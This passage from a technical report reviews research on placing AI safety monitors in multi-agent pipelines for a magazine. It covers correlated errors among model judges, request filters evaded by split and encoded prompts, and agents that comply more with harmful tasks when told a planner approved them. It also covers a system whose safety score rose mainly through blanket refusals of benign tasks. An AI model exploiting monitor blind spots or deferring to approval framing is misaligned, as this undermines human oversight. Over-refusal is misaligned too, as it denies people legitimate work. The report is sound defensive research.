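*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger system, TAO, modelled on how nurses, physicians and specialists share work in a hospital. One agent decides what expertise a case needs, and another assigns each expert to a tier. Up to three agents on the lowest tier screen the case, up to two on the middle tier review it in depth, and one on the top tier handles the hardest cases. Each reviewing agent returns a risk level, a confidence score, its reasons and a recommendation on whether to escalate.

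One recommendation is enough to trigger an escalation, but the tier above can refuse it. The middle tier refused 15% of the cases it received and the top tier refused about 30%. A final agent then reads all the opinions and decides. In one example, a doctor who had prescribed the wrong medicine asked for help with a short apology to the patient. A pharmacist agent escalated the case because the patient had kidney failure and a pacemaker, and the final agent recommended investigating the error immediately.

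Kim and colleagues report that TAO beat the alternatives on four of five healthcare benchmarks. These are the scores with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the four that are easiest to interpret, in percent, with higher scores better:

| Benchmark | One model, plain prompt | One model playing every role | AutoDefense | TAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate answers to difficult medical prompts | 48.5 | 57.9 | 44.4 | 64.6 |
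| SafetyBench, health questions | 90.8 | 87.0 | 85.4 | 92.0 |
| Ethical choices in medical triage | 53.2 | 55.1 | 57.1 | 62.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench, attacks with images resisted | 84.7 | 89.2 | 76.4 | 90.3 |

On the fifth, MedSafetyBench, the researchers describe low scores as safer but treat high scores as better, so TAO's 4.85 out of 5 is hard to interpret.

The most useful comparison is between TAO and a single model that plays every role, because both use tiers. TAO's separate agents scored 1.1 to 6.9 points higher than the single model. Part of the gain may come from worked examples, which TAO's final agent receives and which do not appear in the single model's prompt. The researchers ran no significance tests, and some leads are small. On SafetyBench, TAO was 0.7 points ahead of the next-best method, while its own score had a margin of error of about two points. Using several agents does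 not guarantee an improvement, since AutoDefense did worse than a plain prompt on three of the four benchmarks in the table.

With the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash, TAO also cost about six times as much per case as a plain prompt and took 19 seconds instead of 4. These benchmarks mostly measure whether a system gives safe answers itself, so they provide only indirect evidence of how well it would find a harmful sentence in someone else's draft.

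The researchers also removed agents from each tier. Safety fell most when they removed the three agents on the lowest tier, less when they removed the middle tier, and least when they removed the single agent at the top. Some of this difference is to be expected, since the lowest tier has three agents and the top has only one. A more informative test varied which tier used the strongest models. Putting them on the lowest tier worked almost as well as using them everywhere, while putting them at the top was less safe. A weak agent at the bottom can clear a dangerous case before a strong one reviews it, just as a small first classifier limits the recall of a cascade.

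Six doctors then worked through 20 triage cases and reviewed TAO's decisions. On its own, TAO chose correctly in 8 cases (40%), compared with the doctors' average of 51.8%. With their feedback, it chose correctly in 12 (60%). The feedback corrected four wrong answers and changed no right ones to wrong, but this could be due to chance. If each change had been equally likely to help or harm, all four would have helped about one time in 16. The doctors agreed moderately on whether a case needed human oversight, but hardly at all on whether TAO had dealt with the main safety risks. The study gives some support for involving a doctor, but it didn't test whether several agents are better than one.

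### Why reviewers make the same mistakes

A second reviewer helps only if it catches what the first one misses. Let *m* be the share of harmful passages that each of two checkers misses, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both checkers always miss the same passages. Then

share missed by both = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

If two checkers each miss 10% of unethical or unlawful passages and their errors are independent, both miss the same 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss the same 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. The second checker then catches 45% of the passages the first missed, instead of 90%.

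The same formula applies to false alarms. Suppose the magazine has two checkers that each miss 10% of its 100 harmful passages and wrongly flag 2% of its 9,900 acceptable ones. The result depends on the correlation and on how the software combines the verdicts:

| Arrangement | Harmful passages missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10 | 198 |
| Flag if either does, independent errors | 1 | 392 |
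| Flag if either does, correlation 0.5 | 5.5 | 295 |
| Flag only if both do, independent errors | 19 | 4 |
| Flag only if both do, correlation 0.5 | 14.5 | 101 |

At a correlation of 0.5, flagging every passage that either checker flags would catch 4.5 more harmful passages but raise 97 more false alarms. That trade-off may be acceptable for defamation, but it is much worse than it would be with two independent checkers.

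Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Using the two best models is therefore a poor way to get independent reviews.

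For a larger panel, statisticians convert the correlation into an effective number of independent voters. With *k* reviewers and an average correlation of *ρ*,

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this to nine models from seven companies, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The magazine's checker in entry D1 has a similar task, comparing an accusation with the source file. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

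The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. The comparison with the best judge should be treated with caution, because nobody knows which judge is best without labelled examples. The test also included many sentences on which people disagree.

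Newer models share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56 on general questions and 0.60 on pairs that test safety. On the safety pairs, the panels performed as follows:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of majority vote | Effective number of judges |
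|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | 68.0% | 1.4 |
| Five small open-weight models | 65% | 69.0% | 2.3 |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 67% | 71.3% | 3.1 |

Voting helped the small models and, if anything, hurt the three strong ones. The mixed panel had the most independent judges, because strong and weak models tend to fail on different questions, but its eleven votes combined were only about as accurate as a single strong model was on average. With 300 pairs, differences of two or three points could be due to chance. A panel with more independent judges isn't always more accurate, since on the general questions the three strong models scored 93.3% and the mixed panel 91.5%.

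The pattern also appears in legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but correct answers were often outvoted because models that erred chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

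None of these studies measured how correlated checkers' misses are in magazine copy, where the correlation could be higher or lower. But they give little reason to assume that models' misses are independent, even when the models come from different companies. Combining different types of checker is a more promising way to get independence. Persuasive writing doesn't affect a copy matcher, and a lawyer has read cases that no model has. Anthropic's probe and its external classifier worked well together for the same reason.

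### Favouring its own writing

If the generator and the reviewer are the same model, the reviewer may also favour its own writing, which researchers call self-preference. This differs from a shared error, in which the reviewer overlooks a problem it would overlook in anyone's text. According to *Beyond the Surface* (2025), earlier work has linked self-preference to a model's ability to recognise its own output, among other factors. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) summarises a study in which models that were better at recognising their own output, such as GPT-4, showed a stronger bias.

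The bias varies in size and even direction. *UDA* (2025) compared the scores models gave their own answers with those given by other judges. On one dataset the difference ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models judged their own answers more harshly than other judges did. Part of the effect depends on whether the judge knows who wrote the text. When shown real model names, large models tended to favour their own answers less, while small models favoured theirs more. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also reports that authorship labels can make verdicts more or less favourable. The magazine should therefore leave author and model names out of what the reviewer reads.

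In most of this research, a model judges which of two answers is better, whereas a checker has to decide whether a text breaks a rule. The bias may be smaller when the rule is precise. The bias is a particular risk in systems that rewrite flagged text, such as ComplianceAgent, because the reviewer then has to judge its own correction. In one study summarised in the hiring paper, repeated self-correction made texts more fluent but also strengthened the model's preference for its own output.

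Using another company's model as the reviewer should reduce self-preference, though it won't remove the shared errors described above. The magazine can measure the bias by having its generator and a second model write the same 100 accusations from the same source files, with half of the accusations going beyond the evidence. If the reviewer passes many more unsupported accusations from its own model than from the other model, the magazine should change the reviewer.

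### Moral judgement in groups

Discussion among agents can change their ethical standard as well as their accuracy. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) describes experiments in which copies of the same model discussed moral dilemmas. A utilitarian judges an action by its total consequences, so may accept breaking a moral rule if enough people benefit. After six rounds of discussion, the groups approved of such violations more than a single copy did. The researchers found that incoherent answers were unlikely to explain the change. Factors that make human groups more utilitarian, such as more abstract or less emotional arguments, didn't explain it either.

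One reviewing agent might object to the lawful but cruel profile that describes how the subject's brother killed himself, because the family has a right to be left alone. After discussion, a group of agents might decide to print the details because readers would learn about the dangers of untreated depression. Nobody has shown that groups of reviewers do this with magazine drafts, and the dilemmas in the experiments may be quite different. But the magazine chose its ethical policy deliberately, and it shouldn't let the policy change with the length of the agents' discussion.

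The Luxembourg agents also became more permissive in groups, but possibly for a different reason. They passed messages in a fixed order, while the agents in the moral dilemmas discussed the case over several rounds. Both results are a reason to have each agent record its verdict before reading the others'. An editor can then see whether discussion changed any verdicts, and can find a lone objection even if a joint summary omits it.

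### One good reviewer or several roles

The argument for separate roles is strongest for small models. Zeng and colleagues found that a single agent tended to skip some of the three steps, and that separate agents were more likely to complete them all. Splitting the steps lets a cheap model do work that would otherwise need an expensive one. Wit and Pang put the price of GPT-4.1 at up to ten times that of GPT-3.5, so even three calls to the cheaper model would cost less. But three agents are slower than one. In the AutoDefense tests, one agent took 2.8 seconds per answer and three took 7.0, a delay that would matter in a chatbot but not for a magazine profile.

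Different roles can also produce different views. In *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025), models debated and revised their own answers to harmful prompts. Debaters with identical roles often made similar points, so the researchers tried adding a "devil" that attacks each answer and an "angel" that defends it. In another version, a questioner asked the debaters for evidence. Debate reduced unsafe answers by up to 17.7%. However, these agents were improving their own answers, which is easier than catching a mistake that every agent shares. The researchers kept a separate evaluator to catch those shared mistakes.

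Both arguments are weaker when the model is strong. Zeng and colleagues, writing about GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-70B, concede that one agent was enough to stop most attacks when the model followed instructions well. Current models follow long instructions much better. Giving the same model different roles also does little to make its errors independent, since every role draws on the same training. A single reviewer is also easier to correct. If it passes an unsupported accusation, the magazine has one prompt to examine, whereas with three agents the mistake may lie in the analysis, in the judge's reading of it or in the summary passed between them.

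The magazine can keep the benefit of focus by dividing the work by subject instead of by step, with one agent for each of its four concerns. Each agent would read the whole draft but only its own part of the policy. Any agent could stop the draft, and no judge would weigh a privacy problem against a clean copyright check. Shared errors matter less here because the agents aren't supposed to catch each other's misses.

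The drawback of using several agents is that their false alarms add up. If each of the four agents wrongly flagged 2% of acceptable passages and their errors were independent, together they would flag 7.8%, or about 770 of the magazine's 9,900 acceptable passages. To keep the total at 2%, each agent could wrongly flag only about 0.5%. A cautious prompt that causes few false alarms in one agent can therefore make the whole system tiresome to use.

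For defamation, the magazine may still want a second reviewer. To test how much one would help, it can collect accusations that its lawyers know to be unsupported and that the first reviewer passed, then see how many the second catches. If both reviewers miss 10% of such accusations overall and their errors are independent, the second would catch about 90% of the collected ones. If their errors have the correlation of 0.60 that Hossain and colleagues measured on safety pairs, it would catch only 36%, and the magazine might do better to pay for an hour of a lawyer's time instead.

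## Placing the checker in a chain of agents

A magazine that automates more of its work might use separate agents to search the archives, plan the article, write it, and add the headline and captions. A checker that reads only the editor's request will miss a problem in the headline, while one that reads only the finished page is too late to stop an email that the research agent has already sent to the subject's neighbour. The LessWrong post *architecture matters for multi agent security* notes that splitting the work creates more checkpoints where a harmful task might be recognised. However, each checkpoint may also cover too little of the work to reveal the harm.

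Most of the evidence on where to put checkers comes from automated research systems and medical question answering.

### Four monitors in SafeScientist

SafeScientist turns a research request into a paper. Expert agents discuss the request and settle on an idea, the system calls search tools and simulated laboratory equipment, and a writing module drafts the paper. Zhu and colleagues placed a monitor at each of four points:

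| Monitor | What it reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Request monitor | The user's request | Rejects the request if either of two checkers flags it |
| Discussion monitor | The agents' messages to one another | Adds ethical objections to the discussion |
| Tool monitor | Each proposed use of a tool, with the tool's safety guidelines | Identifies unsafe settings |
| Ethics reviewer | The drafted paper | Has the paper revised to meet the ethical norms of research conferences |

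They compared this design with five earlier research systems. All five reviewed the ethics of the result, two also checked the request, and none monitored the discussion or the tools. One of the two that check requests, Google's Co-Scientist, rejects research goals that look unsafe and still reviews every hypothesis for goals that pass, according to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025).

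SafeScientist's request monitor combines Llama Guard 3 with SafeChecker, a model prompted to look for known jailbreak patterns. Of dangerous requests in plain language, Llama Guard rejected 79.2%, SafeChecker 84.2%, and the two together 86.7%. If their misses had been independent, the pair would have rejected about 97%. When the researchers disguised the requests by splitting them into pieces and encoding them, Llama Guard rejected 73.3%, SafeChecker 56.3%, and the pair 88.3%, which is the rate independent misses would produce. A second checker at the same point may therefore add little on plain text but a good deal against disguises that only one of them misses.

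The researchers tested the tool monitor on 120 tasks with 30 simulated instruments, such as a centrifuge and a high-pressure reactor. In half of the tests, a malicious instructor tried to talk the system into dangerous settings. The share of tool calls that followed the safety rules was:

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Benign user | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Malicious user | 5.8% | 47.5% |

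The monitor removed most of the malicious instructor's influence, but about half of the calls still broke a rule, even for benign users. Many of the rules set numerical limits, such as a maximum pressure, and a program scored the calls against them. A fixed rule with the same limits could have blocked most of the unsafe calls before they ran. For the magazine, a rule that lets the research agent email only people on the editor's list would be more reliable than asking a language model whether each email seems wise.

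### What SafeScientist's safety scores measure

Zhu and colleagues report that SafeScientist improved safety by 35% on 20 risky biology tasks, with the laboratory stage switched off. GPT-4o scored the safety of each result on a scale where 5 is the safest.

| System | Tasks refused | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (an earlier system) | 0% | 2.45 |
| Agent Laboratory (an earlier system) | 15% | 2.45 |
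| SafeScientist without the request monitor | 0% | 3.30 |
| SafeScientist with the request monitor | 90% | 4.83 |

The 35% is the rise from 2.45 to 3.30. The rise from 3.30 to 4.83 came from refusals, each of which automatically scored 5. The 18 refused tasks contributed 90 of about 96.6 total points, leaving 6.6 for the two answered tasks, or 3.3 each. The request monitor made the system refuse far more often, but the papers it still wrote were no safer than before.

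A system that refused everything would have scored a perfect 5, and the test included no harmless tasks that would have revealed needless refusals. Even some of the risky tasks deserve an answer. In half of the benchmark's tasks, the user has no malicious intent. In one example, the user asks for a protocol for handling toxic beryllium dust during alloy tests. If the 20 tasks had the same mix, the monitor must have refused at least eight of the ten without malicious intent.

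The smaller rise, to 3.30, is easier to attribute to the discussion monitor and the ethics reviewer, but the scoring favours them. Zhu and colleagues modelled the scoring prompt on their ethics reviewer, and it gives higher scores for specific safeguards. The reviewer can therefore raise a paper's score by adding a section on access controls while leaving the dangerous method in place. GPT-4o also wrote the papers that it scored. Its scores correlated well with human ratings (0.80) on a sample of 30 research ideas, but this is weak evidence that it scores papers revised to suit the rubric accurately. The same doubt applies to a separate test on 120 tasks, in which the ethics reviewer raised the papers' ethics scores by 44.4%.

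The most useful experiment for placing a checker compared a defending agent in the group discussion with one at the later stage where an agent summarises the idea. However, a caption in the first version of the paper labels the scores for each stage as placeholders. The conference version, which Zhu and colleagues published in November 2025, repeats the headline figure of 35%, and the stage scores need checking against that version before use.

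### Carrying warnings from stage to stage

SafeScientist's monitors work separately, so a concern about the idea doesn't reach the monitor that later approves the tools. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends SafeScientist to pass such concerns on. At each of four stages (idea, experiment, writing and review), a language model assigns one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "block", and records its reasons. Every later stage reads this record. The overall level is the highest one assigned so far, and certain pairs of risks raise it by one more level.

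SciTrace also judges each tool call together with all the calls before it, to catch harm that is spread over several steps. A model decides whether the research request is harmful (*h*), whether the sequence of calls is dangerous (*c*), and how safe the new call is by itself (*t*). The software then computes

score = 0.4*h* + 0.4*c* + *t*,

where *h* and *c* are 1 for yes and 0 for no, and *t* is 0 for safe, 0.1 for uncertain and 0.2 for unsafe. It blocks a call that scores above 0.5, replaces one that scores from 0.4 to 0.5 with a safer alternative, and allows anything lower.

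Suppose the magazine's research agent looks up where a witness works, then the witness's home village, then a school photograph. Each search is ordinary, but together they locate a private person, so *c* is 1 and the software replaces the last search. However, a call that is unsafe by itself scores only 0.2 and goes ahead if the project and the earlier calls are harmless. Anyone who copies the design should add a rule that an "unsafe" rating always stops the call.

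To test the sequence check, Swaminathan and colleagues collected 80 tasks in which SafeScientist had approved every call but GPT-4o judged the whole sequence unsafe. SciTrace flagged at least one call in 63 of them (79%). It did worst in information science, where it caught 9 of 14. In one case it missed, an agent listed an institution's employees, matched them to their publications and then retrieved their salary bands. Cases like this most resemble the magazine's privacy problem. The benchmark again contains only risky tasks, so it can't be used to measure how often SciTrace interrupts harmless research. The extra checks made each run 37% to 44% slower.

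The researchers also added the two parts separately, using the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B:

| Set-up | Safety score | Tasks refused | Safe tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeScientist | 4.75 | 87.0% | 78.1% |
| With carried warnings | 4.81 | 89.5% | 79.2% |
| With the sequence check | 4.78 | 86.8% | 89.7% |
| With both (SciTrace) | 4.89 | 93.0% | 92.5% |

Nearly all of the improvement in tool safety came from the sequence check. Carried warnings made little difference without it. (SafeScientist's 78.1% here is far above the 50.0% that Zhu and colleagues measured, so tool figures from the two papers shouldn't be compared.)

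Another experiment also supports carried warnings less than it first appears to. A malicious agent joined the discussion and tried to steer it towards something dangerous. On average, SafeScientist resisted 39.1% of these attempts and SciTrace 65.2%. Swaminathan and colleagues credit SciTrace's record, which lets it notice gradual persuasion over several messages. But SciTrace's lead was nearly the same for gradual persuasion (26.1 points) as for an attack that simply told an agent to play a different role (25.8 points). If memory explained the improvement, the lead should have been much larger for gradual persuasion, so the explanation is probably something else, such as better prompts.

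The comparison of ethics reviewers looks like the strongest evidence for giving the last checker the full record, but it may also reflect the benefit of SciTrace's other parts. The safety score was 3.42 with no review, 4.12 with SafeScientist's reviewer, and 4.89 with SciTrace's reviewer, which reads every earlier warning. The complete SciTrace system also scored 4.89, whereas the complete SafeScientist system scored 4.75, well above the 4.12 reported for its reviewer. A cleaner test would run SciTrace twice and hide the record from the reviewer in one run.

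Carrying warnings forward is still sensible, because it adds little overhead and a later checker can't use a fact it never receives. The main risk is that an early false alarm makes every later checker more likely to flag harmless content, especially in a system like SciTrace, where the overall level never falls. Each warning should therefore cite its evidence so that a later checker can test it.

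### How a correct warning gets lost

A warning can reach the final stage and still have no effect. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied six systems in which agents play medical specialists, discuss a case and agree on an answer. An automated auditor checked 14,400 runs for ten kinds of failure.

In one case, agents interpreting a brain scan disagreed about whether the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, were enlarged. A minority in the radiology role correctly saw that they were, but two others read them as normal, and the agent that wrote the summary kept the majority's answer. The systems suppressed a correct minority view in this way in 5.1% of all cases. The rate was 3.75% when the agents first summarised their views, but 17% to 19% in the second and third rounds. Part of that increase is probably because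 the later rounds involve harder cases, since agents who already agree have less need of another round. But disputed cases are the ones for which a magazine would want several reviewers.

The summariser could also give an agent's title more weight than the evidence. In a case about a pelvic scan, two specialists stuck to the same answer, but the summariser chose a different one because it followed the agent labelled "Radiology". The auditor found that a role's authority had distorted the reasoning in 28.8% of cases. Agreement could be misleading too. Three agents once chose the same answer using incompatible rules for staging a cancer, and the summariser described the conflict as a difference in terminology.

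Zhu, Gu and colleagues trace many of these errors to handovers between agents. The next agent responds to the discussion instead of the original scan or case notes, and it becomes harder to see where a claim came from. In 98.4% of cases, at least one agent repeated its initial view without going back to the evidence. Later agents seem less likely to drop a warning when it points to something specific. In one case, a reviewer changed the course of the discussion by objecting that 30 attempts at a procedure were too few to dismiss two dangerous failures.

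The exact rates are uncertain because doctors confirmed 152 of the 200 auditor flags they checked and found six failures among 200 items the auditor had passed. The cases were also benchmark questions with known answers. A dispute over whether a profile is cruel has no known answer, so nobody could measure in the same way how often the minority is right.

The magazine could lose a warning even more easily, because its reviewers look for different things. The legal agent might find that the pension fund sentence has no support, while the agents for copyright, privacy and dangerous instructions find nothing. A summary that "three of four reviewers approved the draft" would be true but wouldn't help the editor, since the other three never checked for defamation. The software should send the editor each flag as it was written, with the flagged sentence and the rule it may break, and no agent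 should be able to shorten the flag or vote it down.

### How an earlier approval lowers later caution

Passing on an approval can do harm as well. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, tested systems in which a planning agent breaks a task into steps and an executing agent carries them out. They used 30 harmful tasks, such as stealing passwords or deleting a company's data, and ran each three times. The executing agent received the planner's output either as an ordinary message or with an instruction that the planner had "validated and approved" the task. The table shows how often it complied:

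| Executing agent | Ordinary message | Told that the planner approved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 41.1% | 56.7% | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 38.9% | +11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.1% | 43.3% | +2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.6% | 8.9% | −17 |

The approval made DeepSeek and Gemini more compliant and Claude more cautious, but with only 30 tasks, none of these changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the same model both planned and executed, some changes were still significant after this correction, and the approval raised compliance by 23 points for GPT-4o-mini, 21 for DeepSeek and 18 for Gemini. This is relevant to any magazine that uses one model for the whole chain.

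Changing the prompt's wording had a larger effect. In a separate comparison, GPT and DeepSeek both complied with 60% of harmful tasks when told that the planner had validated them. When the prompt asked them to evaluate the task independently, compliance fell to 13% for GPT and 23% for DeepSeek. With a neutral prompt that mentioned neither approval nor evaluation, compliance was 70% for GPT and 47% for DeepSeek. The improvement therefore came from asking for an independent judgement, since leaving out the approval was not enough, at least for GPT.

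The planner's approval was also a poor sign that a task was safe. All of the tasks were harmful, so each time the planner wrote out steps, it passed on a task that the next agent should have refused. With Claude as planner, GPT-4o-mini complied in 79% of cases when the planner wrote out steps, but in only 6% when the planner refused. Some of this gap would exist even if the planner's response had no effect on GPT-4o-mini, because the planner was more likely to accept tasks that looked harmless.

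The size of these effects depends on which judge scores the answers. The main judge, GPT-4o-mini, counted 13 to 28 points more compliance than the most lenient of three judges. However, the direction of the approval effect for DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude was the same under all three. The tested models are small and cheap, and newer ones may respond differently.

However, a chain of agents can be about as safe as a single model on some benchmarks. *Safety Under Scaffolding* reports 62,808 evaluations of six frontier models, in which a set-up with a critic agent scored within two percentage points of the models used directly. The benchmarks covered matters such as bias, truthfulness and flattery, but not harmful tasks that one agent passes to another.

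Liu and colleagues studied agents that carry out tasks, and nobody has run the same experiment on agents that review drafts. Telling the magazine's legal agent that "the content team has approved this article" would still be unwise, because the approval contains no information about defamation and might make the agent less careful. A warning contains a fact the legal agent can use. The magazine's software should therefore pass warnings forward and withhold approvals.

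### A placement for the magazine

The closest published model for the magazine is the compliance workflow in *Constrained Process Maps for Multi-Agent Generative AI Workflows* (Joshi and Rudow, 2026), which uses GPT-5 agents to check chatbot answers about suicide and self-harm. A content agent reads each answer first. If it labels the answer safe, the review ends. Otherwise, a triage agent sends the answer to either a risk agent, which considers harm to the business and society, or a legal agent. Cases that remain uncertain go to a person.

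Each agent can judge an answer several times and take a majority vote. The researchers compared the chain with a single agent on 112 answers, of which 44 were unsafe. These are averages over five runs:

| | Single agent | Chain, one vote per agent | Chain, five votes per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.8% | 88.0% | 84.3% |
| Cases sent to a person | 17.2 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Misses | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
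| False alarms | 14.8 | 11.2 | 12.0 |
| Time in seconds | 17.7 | 12.3 | 83.6 |

The gain in accuracy is smaller than it looks, because the figures imply that a case sent to a person counted as a wrong answer. With one vote per agent, the chain got about 20 more cases right than the single agent but sent 17 fewer to a person, so actual errors fell only from 15.0 to 12.2. Joshi and Rudow write that the chain reduced misses, which they call false positives, but their own table shows a slight increase that could easily be due to chance. The chain mainly saved human work, which is valuable, but it didn't catch more unsafe answers.

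As in any cascade, the first agent also limits what the chain can catch. Most misses in the runs with three or five votes had split votes, so Joshi and Rudow suggest escalating whenever at least 40% of the votes go against an answer. That helps when the content agent's votes are split, but not when they agree because the agent is checking for the wrong thing. For example, the sentence "A court convicted him of fraud in 2019" is calm, clear and suitable for readers of any age, so a content agent would have no reason to escalate it, even if the source file shows that prosecutors dropped the charge.

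Suppose that 60 of the magazine's 100 harmful passages are unsupported accusations, and that the content agent flags 40% of them and the legal agent 90%. If the legal agent reads only what the content agent escalates, and their misses are independent, it catches 60 × 0.4 × 0.9, or about 22. If it reads every draft, it catches 54. The magazine should therefore run the three reviews side by side. Content review would cover dangerous instructions and the ethical entries in the policy, business review would cover licences and reprints, and legal review would cover defamation and privacy. A complete placement might look like this:

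| Point in the chain | Checker | What it reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Cheap classifier | The editor's request | Escalates requests for dangerous instructions |
| Before each tool call | Fixed rules, then a reviewing agent | The proposed call and all earlier calls | Blocks emails to anyone not on the editor's list; escalates searches that together locate a private person |
| Complete draft | Content, business and legal agents, side by side | The draft, the source file and all open warnings | Any of the three can hold the draft |
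| Final page | Fixed rules and the same three agents | The page as readers will see it, the source file and all open warnings | Any of them can stop publication |

The check on the request is the least important of the four, because the magazine's own editors rarely ask for anything dangerous. The check on tool calls has to come before the action, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. The magazine could save money by running the draft check only once, but the final check is essential because a later agent can add new problems. For example, an accurate article about an investigation can become defamatory if the headline agent calls its subject a "fraudster".

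The case of the witness whom the press may not identify shows how the parts work together. The research agent downloads a trial transcript that contains the witness's name. A fixed rule matches the name against the magazine's list of court orders and opens a warning: "The source file names a protected witness. Do not print the name or any detail that could identify them." The writing agent leaves out the name but describes "a clerk from Otley who kept the pension accounts". The name filter misses this description, and a legal agent that saw only the draft might miss it too.

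The legal agent also receives the warning, so it compares the description with the transcript and holds the draft. Its prompt tells it to judge the text independently, and it doesn't see whether the other two agents passed the draft. The editor changes the description to "a former employee", and the legal agent checks the new sentence and passes it. The software keeps the warning open because the warning applies to everything the magazine prints about the trial. When the headline agent later captions a photograph "The Otley office where the clerk worked", the final check can use the warning to stop the page.

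## Testing whether the checker reduces harm

The magazine has to run the same requests through the system with and without the checker to find out what the checker adds to the generator's refusals and the editor's cuts.

### Comparing four versions of the system

A useful test compares four versions:

| Version | Generator | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| Bare generator | A model without safety training | None |
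| Refusals only | The magazine's usual model | None |
| Simple checker | The usual model | One reviewing agent reads the final page |
| Full design | The usual model | Rules, a classifier and reviewing agents at all four points in the chain |

The simple checker may achieve nearly all of the reduction in harm, as a single AutoDefense agent did, yet it is the version testers are most tempted to leave out. The bare generator matters less to the magazine because a customer who rents a model usually can't get it without its safety training.

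Each version needs harmful and harmless cases, which the magazine can write in pairs. A harmful case could be a request for a paragraph on the businessperson's trial, with a reporter's note that says "convicted" although the source file shows that prosecutors dropped the charge. In the matching harmless case, the file contains the judgment convicting the businessperson. Without the harmless cases, a system can score well by refusing nearly everything, as SafeScientist did.

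Asad and colleagues gave their debating models a memory of past mistakes and included harmless prompts in their tests. One form of memory cut unsafe answers from 21.0% to 6.1%. But Mistral answered fewer of the harmless prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones (59.6%, down from 73.6%), while Llama answered slightly more. The magazine should therefore record for every case whether the system produced harmful text, usable safe text or nothing usable.

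A version can also look safer just because it flags more. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this when they compared Anthropic's older classifiers with the exchange classifier. They set the thresholds so that each design refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then counted the successful attacks. The magazine can likewise set each one to flag the same share of its harmless cases before comparing the versions. It should also hide all the test cases from whoever tunes the checker, since guard models can lose half their recall on prompts they haven't seen.

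### How many cases the test needs

Suppose that 10% of the outputs are harmful with the simple checker and 8% with the full design. If each version gets its own cases, the number needed per version is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The factor 7.85 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, with a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. Here the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1636 / 0.0004, or about 3,200 cases. Large differences need far fewer cases, and small differences between low rates need far more:

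| Harmful output in one version | Harmful output in the other | Cases per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 135 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 10% | 8% | 3,200 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 35,000 |

If the magazine makes three comparisons among the four versions and wants to keep the overall risk of a false result at 5%, the required sample size rises from 3,200 to about 4,300.

Testers need far fewer drafts if they send the same ones to both checkers. Suppose 3% of all drafts are stopped only by the full design and 1% only by the simple checker. The difference is still two points, but about 780 drafts are now enough, because the drafts on which the checkers agree no longer add noise. This works only if the checkers either pass or block each draft. Once warnings or rewrites change what the generator produces, testers can reuse the requests but not the drafts, and they will save less work.

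Near-copies of a test case add less information than independent cases. If an editor writes 30 accusations and a model makes ten versions of each, the test has 300 cases. If the results for versions of the same accusation have a correlation of 0.5, those 300 cases provide only about as much information as 55 independent ones. The same formula gives the effective size of a panel of similar judges.

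A perfect score also doesn't show that a checker never misses harmful content. A checker with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of catching all of 300 independent harmful cases (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049), so zero misses in 300 cases still allows a true rate of about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit after zero misses in *n* cases is about 3/*n*, so a perfect score on the 55 effective cases above would allow a miss rate of more than 5%. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to plan a search for rare failures. In 100,000 conversations, a failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

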